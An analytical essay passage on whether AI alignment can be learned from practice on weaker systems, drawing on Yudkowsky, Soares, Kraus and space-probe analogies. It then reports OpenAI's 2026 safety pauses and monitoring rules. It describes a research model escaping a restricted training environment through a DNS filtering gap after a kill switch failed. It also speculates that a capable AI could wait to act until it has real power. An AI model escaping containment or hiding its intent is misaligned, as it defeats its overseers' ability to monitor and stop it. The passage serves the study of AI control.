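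Ruthenis had already explained in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* why practice on weaker systems might teach the wrong lessons. The post treats general intelligence as something that a system either has or lacks. When it first appears in an AI, it may control very little of the AI's behaviour, with specialised habits controlling the rest. Researchers would then learn to control the habits, and methods aimed at the general intelligence would look like a waste of effort. By the time the general intelligence dominated the AI's behaviour, the AI would probably be significantly smarter than people. Ruthenis thinks that experiments on a weak general AI would still help if researchers had tools to find this component and study it directly.

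In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the best-known case that researchers get only one attempt at AI alignment. They argue that researchers can safely test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on an AI strong enough to do so. They compare this to relying on tests on Earth for a spacecraft that has to survive near Mars.

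In his essay about Mars probes, Yudkowsky argues that the last step in aligning an AI will be new however much people have practised beforehand, and that failing at it will be irreversible. This view is often misread as a claim that people must align an AI by pure theory, or that they will learn nothing from weaker systems, but he claims neither. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and without that knowledge Mars Observer would have failed sooner. He adds that an AI can behave differently when it has real power. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they would steal a billion, because an intelligent thief would wait for the larger sum.

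People who work on alignment need heuristics for controlling a very capable AI, which is itself part of the environment. Practice on weaker systems will help if they have the same structure in the respects that matter. In Brooks's simulations of Michie's matchbox machine, practice against a random opponent hardly prepared the machine for a perfect player, while practice against an opponent that made occasional errors prepared it almost completely. Nobody knows which case AI will resemble, and neither simulated opponent was trying to mislead the machine.

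In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) is more hopeful about practice on weaker systems. He asks why there should be such a clean break between an AI weak enough to study and the first one that could kill everyone. If abilities increase gradually, researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Unlike evolution, to which the book compares AI training, engineers can pause, examine the result and make changes. Kraus says this approach could remain useful as long as there is no sudden jump in abilities, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

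Gradual progress would help, but Yudkowsky argues that a gradual process can still fail. Mars Observer travelled to Mars continuously, and the German army crossed the French border one battalion at a time in 1940, but in neither case did anyone learn fast enough to prevent disaster. The benefit of gradual progress depends on how much researchers can learn and change between the first clear warning and the point at which a mistake becomes fatal. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an online essay about the danger from AI, one commenter estimated that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely.

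A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called the disagreement quantitative. Both sides accept that some lessons from weaker systems will carry over, and that at some point people will have to trust a system they could not safely test. They disagree about how many lessons will carry over. The commenter complained that stories about space probes can't settle this for AI, which is fair, but the hopeful side hasn't measured it either.

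Kraus also criticises the book's account of how a disaster might happen. In its story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing. This looks less plausible now. By the time a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026, OpenAI had already paused training twice because of safety problems. Developers respond to warnings at least to some extent, though their responses may not be good enough.

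### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI announced the first of these pauses in August 2026, after a hack involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also introduced rules under which automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the training run or test.

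About a month later, on September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

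In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described another set of rules, which cover research, use by staff and public release. Training now takes place without a live internet connection. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet anyway, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem.

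Someone who expects trial and error to work can cite this escape as an example. It revealed faults in the filter and the kill switch while the model was still weak enough for OpenAI to regain control. OpenAI then changed the design of its whole training environment instead of only closing the gap. A careful engineer could in principle have found both faults by studying the system beforehand, but OpenAI had just revised its rules without finding them.

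Yudkowsky's argument suggests a more pessimistic reading. The kill switch was supposed to make other mistakes recoverable, but it failed when the company needed it, much as Viking 1's last update disabled the antenna needed to receive a correction. The August rules had not prevented the September escape. A more capable model might have used its access before anyone could react, or it might have recognised that it was too early to act and done nothing suspicious.

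OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain its systems, so it can look for faults without waiting for a real escape. The tests can reveal the gaps that today's models can find and do report, but a more capable model may find others.
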